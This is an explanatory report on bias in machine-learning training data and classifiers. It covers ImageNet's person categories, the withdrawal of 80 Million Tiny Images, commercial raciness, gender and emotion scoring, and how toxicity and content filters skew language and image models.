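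Most developers who used ImageNet never trained on those categories. They used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, which had only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier limited to those 1,000 categories cannot label anyone a wrongdoer. However, people also appear in many of the subset's pictures of objects. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found 62 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures in the subset, mostly of women who had apparently not consented. Better labels would not fix these problems, because they come from the choice of pictures.

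Some developers did use the full collection. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) started from the original 21,841 categories, dropped about half of them, and trained models on the remaining 12.4 million images. The cleaning removed only 13% of the images, so most of the dropped categories must have had few examples.

Training of this kind is usually a first stage. A developer then replaces the model's categories with new ones, such as plant diseases, and trains it further. The model can no longer output the old labels, but it keeps some of the visual patterns it learned from them. Those patterns might affect how it processes pictures of people. Testing for that would require training the same model with and without the unsafe categories.

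ImageNet's unsafe categories also spread to other datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures. This does not show that any Tencent product applied the labels to its users.

### Why MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images

An older collection used WordNet with even less checking. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built 80 Million Tiny Images by running WordNet's nouns through image search engines, shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels and labeling each image with its search word. According to the instructions for their *Tiny Images Dataset*, it had 75,846 nouns and about 79.3 million pictures, and people had checked only a very small portion of the pictures against the noun.

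Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among the nouns. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the n-word, and others with "rape suspect" or "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane recommended removing the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team planned to do. Instead, the creators withdrew the whole collection in the summer of 2020, after the technology site The Register contacted MIT about it. They apologised and asked researchers to delete their copies.

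The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints the dataset creators' explanation. They said that there were too many pictures, and that the pictures were so small that people could find them hard to recognise. Even if people could inspect every picture, the creators could not guarantee that all the offensive ones would be found.

The creators could have deleted everything filed under a slur without looking at any images, because an index recorded the noun for every picture. This would have left offensive pictures under harmless nouns, and VentureBeat reported that the collection included photographs taken up women's skirts. The difficulty of checking the images is a good reason not to promise a clean set of pictures, but it does not apply to the labels.

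Size was probably not the decisive problem, because checking the images would have been expensive but possible, at least for pictures that people could recognise. Crawford and Paglen report that ImageNet's workers sorted about 50 images a minute. At that speed, looking once at every image in Tiny Images would take about 26,000 hours, and ImageNet's builders had organised checks on twice as many candidate images.

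Removing the slurs might still have left the collection full of wrong labels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that most of the pictures had no label that several people had agreed on, so the accuracy of many labels was unknown.

### What remains

Withdrawing a dataset does not remove existing copies. A file-sharing page offers the full collection of tiny images by Fergus and colleagues, and recorded one download in ten days. CIFAR-10, a small collection that researchers often use to test image classifiers, contains some of the same pictures. Its makers labelled them separately, so the slurs did not carry over.

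Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting a dataset also causes a problem, because systems already trained on it keep working while outsiders lose the evidence they would need to trace a fault to the dataset's labels. Keeping a restricted copy for auditors would address this better than leaving the data open to everyone. Removing the person categories from ImageNet seems to have done little harm to ordinary research. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* had built a test from 5,000 of the old categories, and its researchers found all of them in the new release with the same pictures.

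Developers often train newer image models on captions from the web instead of dictionary categories. The model learns to match each picture with its caption, so the caption serves as a label, though its writer had no labeling guidelines and usually didn't know it would be used this way. Search engines also used captions to find the pictures for ImageNet, but ImageNet's workers then had to confirm that each picture matched its category. A model trained directly on captions can learn an insult that no second person has checked.

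*Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found pornography, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. The problem is harder to correct than in ImageNet, where twelve students could read through 2,832 categories, because captions don't come from a fixed list. Deleting every caption that contains a slur would also remove harmless ones, such as a caption for a photograph of a protest sign, and would miss insults made in ordinary words.

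Careful researchers still check by hand when the collection is small enough. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) screened its test pictures for sexual and violent content, and for jokes in the picture or caption that most people would find offensive. Twelve people cleaned the data in batches, and a new annotator then checked each batch again. At 50 pictures a minute, checking all 400 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M once would take more than 130,000 hours.

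## What went wrong when image services scored raciness, gender and emotion?

Image services gave definite answers about whether a picture was sexually suggestive, what gender a person was, and what the person felt, although these often cannot be determined from a photograph. Anyone who labels pictures for these attributes has to guess. For emotion, researchers have shown that annotators' guesses depend partly on the gender of the face, and that a model trained on those guesses repeats the bias. The evidence on raciness and gender is weaker because nobody outside the companies has seen the training labels. Some of those errors look more like the result of skewed associations than of flawed labels, and others occurred because the services offered only two gender categories.

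Unlike ImageNet Roulette, these services were commercial products. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others sell image analysis to developers, who send in a picture and receive labels or scores. The developer decides how to use them, as websites did with Perspective's toxicity scores.

### Raciness

Companies use "raciness" to mean how sexually suggestive a picture is. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) quotes Google's definition, which includes "skimpy or sheer clothing, strategically covered nudity, lewd or provocative poses" and close-ups of sensitive body areas. Google says the list is not complete. Two annotators could follow this definition and still disagree about whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit is racy.

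Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, became interested in these scores in May 2021, when his LinkedIn post with a picture of two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour instead of his usual 1,000 or so. He posted the same text with a different picture and got 849 views. Mauro and the journalist Hilke Schellmann then ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). The photographs showed men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity.

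One picture came from the US National Cancer Institute and showed how to do a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible rating for raciness. Microsoft's was 82% confident that it was "explicitly sexual in nature", and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's tool also rated a photograph of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy. Microsoft's raciness scores for several other pictures were:

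| Photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| Pregnant belly | 90% |
| Two women in underwear | 96% |
| Two men in underwear | 14% |
| Mauro in long trousers, bare-chested | under 22% |
| Mauro wearing a bra | 97% |
| Mauro with a bra held beside him | 99% |

The results for the breast examination picture may show a fault in the categories. An annotator who applied Google's definition literally could have marked such a picture as racy, since it is a close-up of a sensitive body area. Amazon's label may have been accurate. The company told The Guardian that its service only reports what it detects and leaves human moderators to judge whether a picture is appropriate. Microsoft's result is harder to defend, because a medical demonstration is not sexual, however much skin it shows.

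The pictures of Mauro are the most informative, because the same man got very different scores depending on whether there was a bra in the picture. The tool had apparently learned to treat bras as a sign of raciness. The women in the underwear photograph were presumably wearing bras, which could explain much of the difference between their score and the men's. The association between bras and raciness would be skewed if most pictures of bras in the training data came from lingerie advertisements or pornography.

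Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics research group, gave the journalists a different explanation. She thought straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might see a man working out as fit and a woman working out as racy. She also thought the annotators might have come from a more conservative culture than the people in the pictures. Both ideas are plausible, but Mitchell inferred them from the scores. None of the three companies has published its training labels or said who assigned them, so this explanation belongs in the lowest evidence grade.

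The pictures that developers collect could also cause the bias, even if annotators add none. DW analysed more than 20,000 images and websites from Google's image search, using Google's raciness tool. The tool marked 41 of the first 100 results for "Brazilian women" as racy, but only 9 of the first 100 for the same phrase in Portuguese. Over 40% of results were racy for Brazilian and Dominican women, compared with 4% for American women. DW's journalists checked every flagged picture by hand and decided that the results were still useful. A developer who gathered training pictures with English searches could therefore get a collection in which pictures of women, or of women of a particular nationality, really were more likely to be racy.

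### What the companies answered

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The Guardian that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. The newspaper published scores for individual pictures but no error rates for either sex, so its article doesn't refute her claim. Crampton gave no figures to support it. While the journalists were still testing, Microsoft removed the button that let anyone try the tool on a web page, and users then needed an account and some code. Google replied that it was still improving its classifiers.

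We also don't know how much these scores affected anyone's audience. In a second experiment on LinkedIn, the photograph of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the one of two men got 655. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but LinkedIn did not say whether it used Microsoft's raciness score. The experiment also included too few posts to rule out chance or some other feature of the site's ranking.

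The link to Instagram is weaker still. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of childbirth and breastfeeding, says that Instagram's restrictions on her pictures devastated her business. The three companies' tools rated some of her photographs as racy or explicit, but Instagram belongs to Meta, which declined to comment, and the journalists had no access to its filters.

Nobody seems to have published a retest of the three companies' raciness scores. In the closest later study, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three "not safe for work" image classifiers on artistic nudes. The classifiers' performance depended on the gender of the person shown and the style of the work. Performance improved when the researchers used a method that considered text as well as the image, which suggests that a lack of context was part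 of the problem.

Researchers now use such detectors as measuring tools. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran them on AI-generated pictures of men and women, while acknowledging that the detectors may flag women more readily than men. Filtering with these detectors can also remove images of women from other models' training data.

### Correct labels that still treat women differently

Official portraits of US Congress members are useful for testing whether software describes men and women alike, because the members all have the same job and pose in much the same way. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran these portraits through Google's Cloud Vision service and repeated the analysis with Microsoft's and Amazon's services. They also studied pictures members had posted on Twitter, and paid crowd workers to check Google's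 labels on 9,250 of those pictures.

The workers mostly agreed with the labels from Google's service. But the service returned only about five labels per picture, of the many that would have been true, and its selection differed for men and women. After adjusting for race, age and party, the researchers estimated that a woman's portrait got 5.3 labels about body or physical traits, compared with 1.8 for a man's. Men got 4.7 labels about occupation and women got 3. The service labelled men "spokesperson", "military officer" and "white collar worker". The only occupation label it gave women more often than men was "television presenter".

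To measure this, the researchers compared how often the service mentioned something that was visible in both groups' pictures. For hair, equal treatment would mean

P("hairstyle" | hair visible, woman) = P("hairstyle" | hair visible, man).

By the researchers' count, women were at most 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but the service returned "hairstyle" for more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. A developer who checked only whether each label was correct would have missed this difference.

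Google's service also failed to detect women more often than men. It detected a person in 75.5% of congresswomen's portraits and 85.8% of congressmen's. Of the people crowd workers saw in the Twitter pictures, it detected 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men.

These errors can mislead people who never look at the labels for individual pictures. Lockhart (2020), one of the study's researchers, explains in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* that Google's labels made it appear that Democrats tweeted more pictures of girls than Republicans did. But the service sometimes labelled adult congresswomen "girl", and more of the Democrats were women, so the difference might have come entirely from the software.

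Training data could produce such results in at least two ways. Annotators might have mentioned hair when they saw a woman but not when they saw a man. If the developer then treated every unmentioned item as absent, the men's pictures would be wrongly labeled "no hairstyle", even though no annotator had entered that label. Alternatively, the data might have contained a skewed association. Schwemmer and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate suits only with men because only the men in its training pictures wore them.

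Skewed associations in the training data seem a better explanation than careless annotation for Microsoft's strangest results. Its service returned "cake" and "kitchen" for congresswomen's portraits that showed neither. A collection with many correctly labelled pictures of women in kitchens could easily have caused this, but it is hard to see how careless annotators could have. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation fits Google's labels because, as the researchers point out, only some Google employees know what data the company used.

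### When a form has only two answers

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial services and found that every gender classifier among them sorted people into two categories, usually "male" and "female". They then tested four of the services on 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used to describe their own gender. They left out pictures in which the face was unclear or mostly hidden. The table shows how often each service's answer matched the hashtag.

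| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the categories alone. If a share *s* of the people in a collection are neither men nor women, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *s*, no matter how good the photographs, annotators or model are.

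Non-binary people made up three-sevenths of this collection (*s* = 3/7), so even a perfect two-category classifier would have been right only 57.1% of the time. The four services averaged 50.5% over all seven hashtags. Of their 49.5% error rate, 42.9 percentage points came from having only two categories and 6.6 from mistaking men for women or the reverse. The researchers chose the mix of hashtags, so these totals don't measure error rates in the general population, where *s* is far smaller, though the error rate for non-binary people would still be 100%.

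The confidence scores don't reveal this problem to developers. One of the services, Kairos, returned separate scores for "male" and "female" that added up to 1, so one was always at least 0.5, and a low score for one meant a high score for the other. The service could not report that neither applied.

The errors on trans men and trans women need another explanation, because the correct answer was available. Scheuerman and colleagues think the training data probably left out trans people, or at least those whose appearance did not fit conventional expectations. That would be under-representation. But if annotators had to judge gender by looking at a face, they may also have labelled some trans men in the data as women, and the model would have learned those mistakes. The test cannot tell these causes apart. It also cannot show whether the trans men in the photographs looked less typical than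 trans men in general, since people chose which pictures to post under the hashtag. (Some of the people who used #man or #woman may have been trans as well.)

Misclassification can be painful even when it has no other consequences. Three of the services classified a trans woman as male in a picture captioned with a complaint that a shop had called her "sir" even after she had spent an hour getting ready.

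Adding a third gender category would stop a service from automatically misclassifying every non-binary person, but annotators would still have to guess, because no facial appearance marks someone as non-binary. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that such technical fixes overlook the person in the picture, whose gender is a matter of self-identification. On that view, the label should come from that person, and a service that has only a photograph lacks the information to assign it.

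### Smiling basketball players

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, compared how Microsoft's Face API and Face++, a Chinese company's service, interpreted emotion in the faces of Black and white men. She used 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. The players were similar in age, build and clothing, and all looked at the camera.

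In an article for The Conversation, Rhue describes two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same score for smiling, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players. Microsoft's service scored Black players as three times as contemptuous as white players.

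Face++ rated Black players as angrier no matter how much they smiled, while Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Human prejudice could produce the pattern in Microsoft's ratings, since people tend to rely on stereotypes when the evidence is unclear. Rhue suggests that the software reflected existing human biases.

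Her study did not test whether the bias came from the labels. The training data may have contained too few Black faces, or too few smiling ones. The players' expressions may also have differed in ways that the smile score did not capture, and nobody had checked whether the software that produced the score was fair. Supporting the label explanation would require evidence that annotators assign different emotions to people with the same expression.

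### Same muscles, different labels

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, did this for men and women. They needed a description of each face that did not depend on anyone's impression of its mood, so they used a coding system that psychologists had developed for individual muscle movements. In this system a happy expression combines two movements: raised cheeks (called AU6) and lip corners pulled up (AU12). The labels are unbiased if, for each combination of movements,

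P("happy" | AU6, AU12, woman) = P("happy" | AU6, AU12, man).

Under the formula, a collection can contain more happy women than happy men, as long as annotators label the same expression the same way for both.

The researchers detected the movements with software. They first compared its results with experts' codes for 24,600 pictures and found it equally accurate for men and women on both movements. Then they applied it to five datasets of labelled faces. For faces that showed both movements, annotators had chosen "happy" this often:

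| Dataset | Where the pictures came from | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The differences were statistically significant in all three web datasets but in neither laboratory dataset. The pattern was reversed for anger. Among faces with lowered brows, RAF-DB's annotators labelled 29.5% of the men "angry" but only 6.1% of the women.

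Chen and Joo think the laboratory labels were better because experts had checked them, while untrained people labelled the web pictures. People in the laboratory also posed particular expressions, so labellers had less to guess. But the laboratory datasets are small, so KDEF could have a bias as large as ExpW's even though its 6.7-point difference was not significant.

A model trained on AffectNet's human labels was then used to label another half a million pictures. When neither movement was present, it labelled 23.6% of the women and 15.1% of the men as "happy", a wider gap than the human annotators had produced.

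### Changing the labels

To test whether the labels caused a model's bias, the researchers changed them. For each combination of facial movements in ExpW, they calculated the average share of "happy" labels, then switched randomly chosen men's labels from "unhappy" to "happy" and women's labels from "happy" to "unhappy" until both groups had that share. They compared a model trained on the new labels with one trained on the originals, using laboratory pictures in which 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were happy.

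| Training labels | Women classified as happy | Men classified as happy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 33.4% | 5.7 points |
| Changed | 36.6% | 36.0% | 0.5 points |

Choosing labels at random must have made some correct ones wrong, so the new labels were fairer between the groups but not necessarily more accurate for any one face.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers describe balancing the relabelled data by gender and muscle movement but do not mention balancing the original data, so the balancing may have caused part of the improvement. The results also vary between training runs. In a related test with five runs, the gap for an uncorrected model averaged 5.9 points with a spread of 3.5.

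That related test helps with the first weakness. Four existing methods designed for unbalanced collections of pictures left average gaps of 2.9 to 7.6 points. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to treat faces with the same muscle movements alike, left an average gap of 0.6 points. If the mix of pictures had been the main problem, the existing methods should have done better. The label explanation for gender therefore gets the top evidence grade, "tested by experiment", although the researchers tested a stand-in model and not the commercial services themselves.

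These results make it more credible that biased labels explain Rhue's findings, because they show that ordinary annotators can let a stereotype influence how they label expressions and that a model can learn the stereotype from those labels. They do not show that this happened with race. Chen and Joo also compared "happy" labels across racial groups and found no consistent bias. Among faces with both movements in ExpW, annotators had labelled 83.3% of Black faces and 81.0% of white faces "happy". Chen and Joo did not publish the same comparison for anger or contempt, the emotions that the services Rhue tested assigned too often to Black players. Researchers could run it on any dataset with enough Black faces, but they would need Face++'s and Microsoft's training labels to confirm the result for those services.

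The same caution applies to smiles. Google's service labelled more than 90% of the congresswomen "smile" but fewer than 25% of the congressmen, whereas a member of Schwemmer's team counted smiles, many of them borderline, on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. The annotators that Chen and Joo studied showed a gap of about 10 points between women and men, much smaller than the software's. A cut-off score could have magnified a small bias if most of the men's smiles scored just below it. The software may also have used other features as clues. Chen and Joo cite a study in which a smile classifier became more likely to label a photograph "smiling" when researchers edited it to remove a beard or add lipstick.

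### Withdrawing a label and improving it

In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" and switched to "person", according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". Removing the two labels ended the guaranteed errors for non-binary people, which relabelling the training images could not have done.

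After Google's change, developers could no longer ask the service whether someone was a woman. Lockhart welcomed the change but wrote nine months later that the service still guessed people's occupations in a gendered way. Whether it labeled someone a "television presenter", for example, might still depend on whether the person was a woman. His evidence came from before the change, so it cannot show whether Google had also adjusted the occupation labels.

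Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states and gender, along with age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft (2022) said that experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that inferences from faces do not carry over reliably between regions and groups of people. If that is right, a label such as "angry" is a poor proxy for what someone feels, even when every annotator agrees on it. Correcting the gender bias that Chen and Joo found would make a model describe expressions more evenly across genders, but it would still not make the model better at detecting feelings.

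Annotators could label some of the withdrawn attributes quite accurately, such as facial hair, which is easy to see. But Microsoft also worried that customers would use sensitive attributes to stereotype people or deny them services, and accurate labels do not prevent that.

Microsoft kept the technology for some purposes, including Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the company withdrew emotion inference only from the Azure Face service. For other products, it promised careful analysis, which is a much weaker commitment.

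The European Union restricted the use of emotion recognition instead of relying on companies to stop selling it. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies even if a system works equally well for Black and white staff. It does not cover other settings or require anyone to correct training labels.

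Raciness scores stayed on sale after both companies had withdrawn their gender labels. Platforms have a reason to want the scores because they need some way to find pornography. They could instead ask for a narrower label, such as whether a picture shows a bare breast, and set their own rule for medical pictures. Annotators would then have to guess less, though the rule might still treat women and men differently.

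## What happened when biased filters chose other models' training data?

In experiments, small language models trained on filtered data became worse at predicting text by and about minority groups, and an image generator trained on data chosen by the filters for OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced fewer pictures of women. The experiments do not show how much of the filters' bias came from flawed labels, since some of it probably came from unbalanced examples or from real differences in what is on the web. Developers of newer models publish little about their filters, but the toxicity classifiers that outsiders have tested remove far less text than the filters in the early experiments did.

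### How a filter leaves a gap

Large models learn from far more web pages and pictures than people could check, so developers often run a classifier over the collection and delete whatever scores above a threshold. If the classifier wrongly scores text in a dialect as abusive, a model trained on what remains gets few examples of that dialect and learns little about it.

The wrongful removal of text from training data is harder to notice than the wrongful removal of a post, whose author can complain. The developer's tests may also miss it, because developers usually test a model on part of the same filtered collection. Suppose 1% of web pages are in a certain dialect, and a filter removes 80% of those pages and 10% of all others. The dialect then makes up only 0.22% of the remaining pages, including the test pages. The model could do twice as badly on the dialect and its average result would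 barely change.

### Filtering the training text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with Perspective in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of about 365 million web documents. They then trained the same model on three filtered versions of C4, made by removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold.

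They compared the models by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each word or word piece that actually came next. A higher loss means worse prediction.

| Filter removed documents scoring above | Documents kept | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
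| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The large rise in the last column was intended, because the researchers wanted a model that was bad at producing toxic text. But filtering also worsened the model's predictions of harmless text about some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the actresses. It also rose more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans, and most of all for those about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Wikipedia biographies contain little abuse, so the model's reduced ability to predict abuse is unlikely to explain these gaps.

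The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for white-aligned tweets, even though it was already higher for AAE tweets (5.53 compared with 4.77).

These filters were very strict. The strictest removed 78% of C4, whereas a filter set at a score of 0.5 would have removed only 0.6% of its documents. Some of the damage may have come from having less training text, which could hurt rarer kinds of writing most. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much of the damage came from this.

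Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can hide a bias almost completely. Their result concerns filters that block a finished model's outputs. If every text has at least a probability *ε* of getting past the filter, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) can rise by no more than

−(1/*n*) ln *ε*.

A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, for example, could raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05. A developer who looked only at the loss might conclude that the filter was harmless. The researchers warn that filtering the training data has similar problems, so a small gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness.

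### Steering a finished model

Developers can also use toxicity labels to change a model after its main training. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments only. Two, PPLM and GeDi, steered each prediction away from toxic text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and chose the least toxic. All four relied on Civil Comments, Jigsaw's collection of labelled comments from online forums.

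The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. To test dialect, the researchers used pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in AAE and in white-aligned English, which rules out a difference in subject matter. GPT-2's perplexity was initially about three times as high on the AAE versions, and this ratio approached 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi.

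That last figure comes from an extreme setting, but crowd workers noticed a difference at ordinary settings too. They compared the altered models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned prompts with the original GPT-2's. All four methods made the text less toxic. They also made it worse, especially after AAE prompts, when the altered models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame two faults in the labelled data: annotators who misjudged AAE, and a collection in which many toxic comments attacked minorities. They did not repeat the test with either fault corrected, so their experiment shows that detoxifying a model with this data harmed its handling of AAE, but the role of the labels is an inference from earlier research. The DeepMind study has the same limit because it used Perspective unchanged.

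Neither study tested a chatbot the public used, and the models in both were much smaller than today's. A current model learns from much more text and might be less affected by the gaps a filter leaves in its training data.

### When the filter also grades the model

Many researchers used Perspective both to clean training data and to judge the models that came out. Of the 241 papers in their survey, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They describe a circle with three steps:

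1. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for new toxicity datasets and for methods of detoxifying models.
2. They tested models trained on those labels against Perspective's scores, or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.
3. They used Perspective to grade text generators built with its own labels.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a model the first half of a sentence, let it write a continuation, and score the result with Perspective. Suppose Perspective wrongly scores harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. If a developer uses it to filter training data, those sentences are removed, the model writes fewer of them, and its benchmark score improves because of Perspective's error.

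In the DeepMind study, 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models harmless. Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. By Perspective's scores, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 72% of AAE tweets and 59% of white-aligned tweets. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10, though they rated only 100 continuations for each dialect.

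Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and score them. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, so both tools had learned from labels that Jigsaw collected and could easily share mistakes even though they were separate.

Hartmann and colleagues say their account rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They did not measure how much the circle distorted results across the field.

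Perspective's scores also changed without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. Around 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its totals (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall of 46%.

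The researchers also rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Some of these changes may have corrected old errors, but the rescoring cannot show which version was right. Improving Perspective could not help a model already trained on text that an earlier version had filtered. The developer would have to return to the unfiltered collection and retrain the model.

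### Filters in recent language models

Most developers do not publish enough to show what their filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in very general terms, if at all. They then ran seven filters on English web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. Six of the results were:

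| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels, used for the Dolma collection | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| List of sexual words, used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

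The Dolma classifier removed women three times as often as men, but it removed less than 1% of either. The filter's purpose probably justified some of the difference, because the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The last two filters, which select for writing quality, removed far more text than any of the toxicity classifiers.

Studies of dialect and slang also suggest that toxicity labels are only a small part of the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white mainstream English. Their counts imply that C4's word list, which has no training labels, removed about 37% of the documents that software had identified as AAE, compared with about 8% of all documents. However, native speakers found features of AAE in fewer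 than half of the identified documents they checked. Deas and colleagues think the choice of websites may matter more than the filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a small model handled slang terms was related to Dolma's quality scores but not significantly to its toxicity scores.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, reports that two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that training-data filters flagged. Both annotators were linguistics students, and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for filters in general. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The audit reports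 no comparable gap for the two filters that had learned from examples, but it did find such a gap in three "guardrails", models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

A few developers do describe what they do, and their methods vary:

- *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. They published the classifiers, so outsiders can test them for bias.
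- *Olmo 3* (2025) reports removing pages with banned words in their web addresses, about 1% of the total.
- *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, describes a filter based on the same word list as C4's. It acts on the share of swear words in a text, so a single one need not remove a long document.
- *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi model, says that the developers put 498,892 documents with high toxicity scores, about 0.6% of the total, into a separate dataset.

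The Hindi developers' approach is the most useful for finding label bias because researchers can read what the classifier rejected. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of "not safe for work" content only in general terms.

### Why DALL·E 2's filters removed women

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, after using classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, explains how the company built those classifiers. Staff wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and did not belong in it. People then labeled more pictures in rounds, which included pictures the current classifier had flagged and pictures similar to ones it was known to have missed. OpenAI set the final thresholds to catch nearly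 all the violent and sexual pictures, even though this also removed many harmless ones.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered collection. The first version produced more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the second produced almost only men.

The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. That drop seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives, so the filters may have affected some kinds of picture much more than others.

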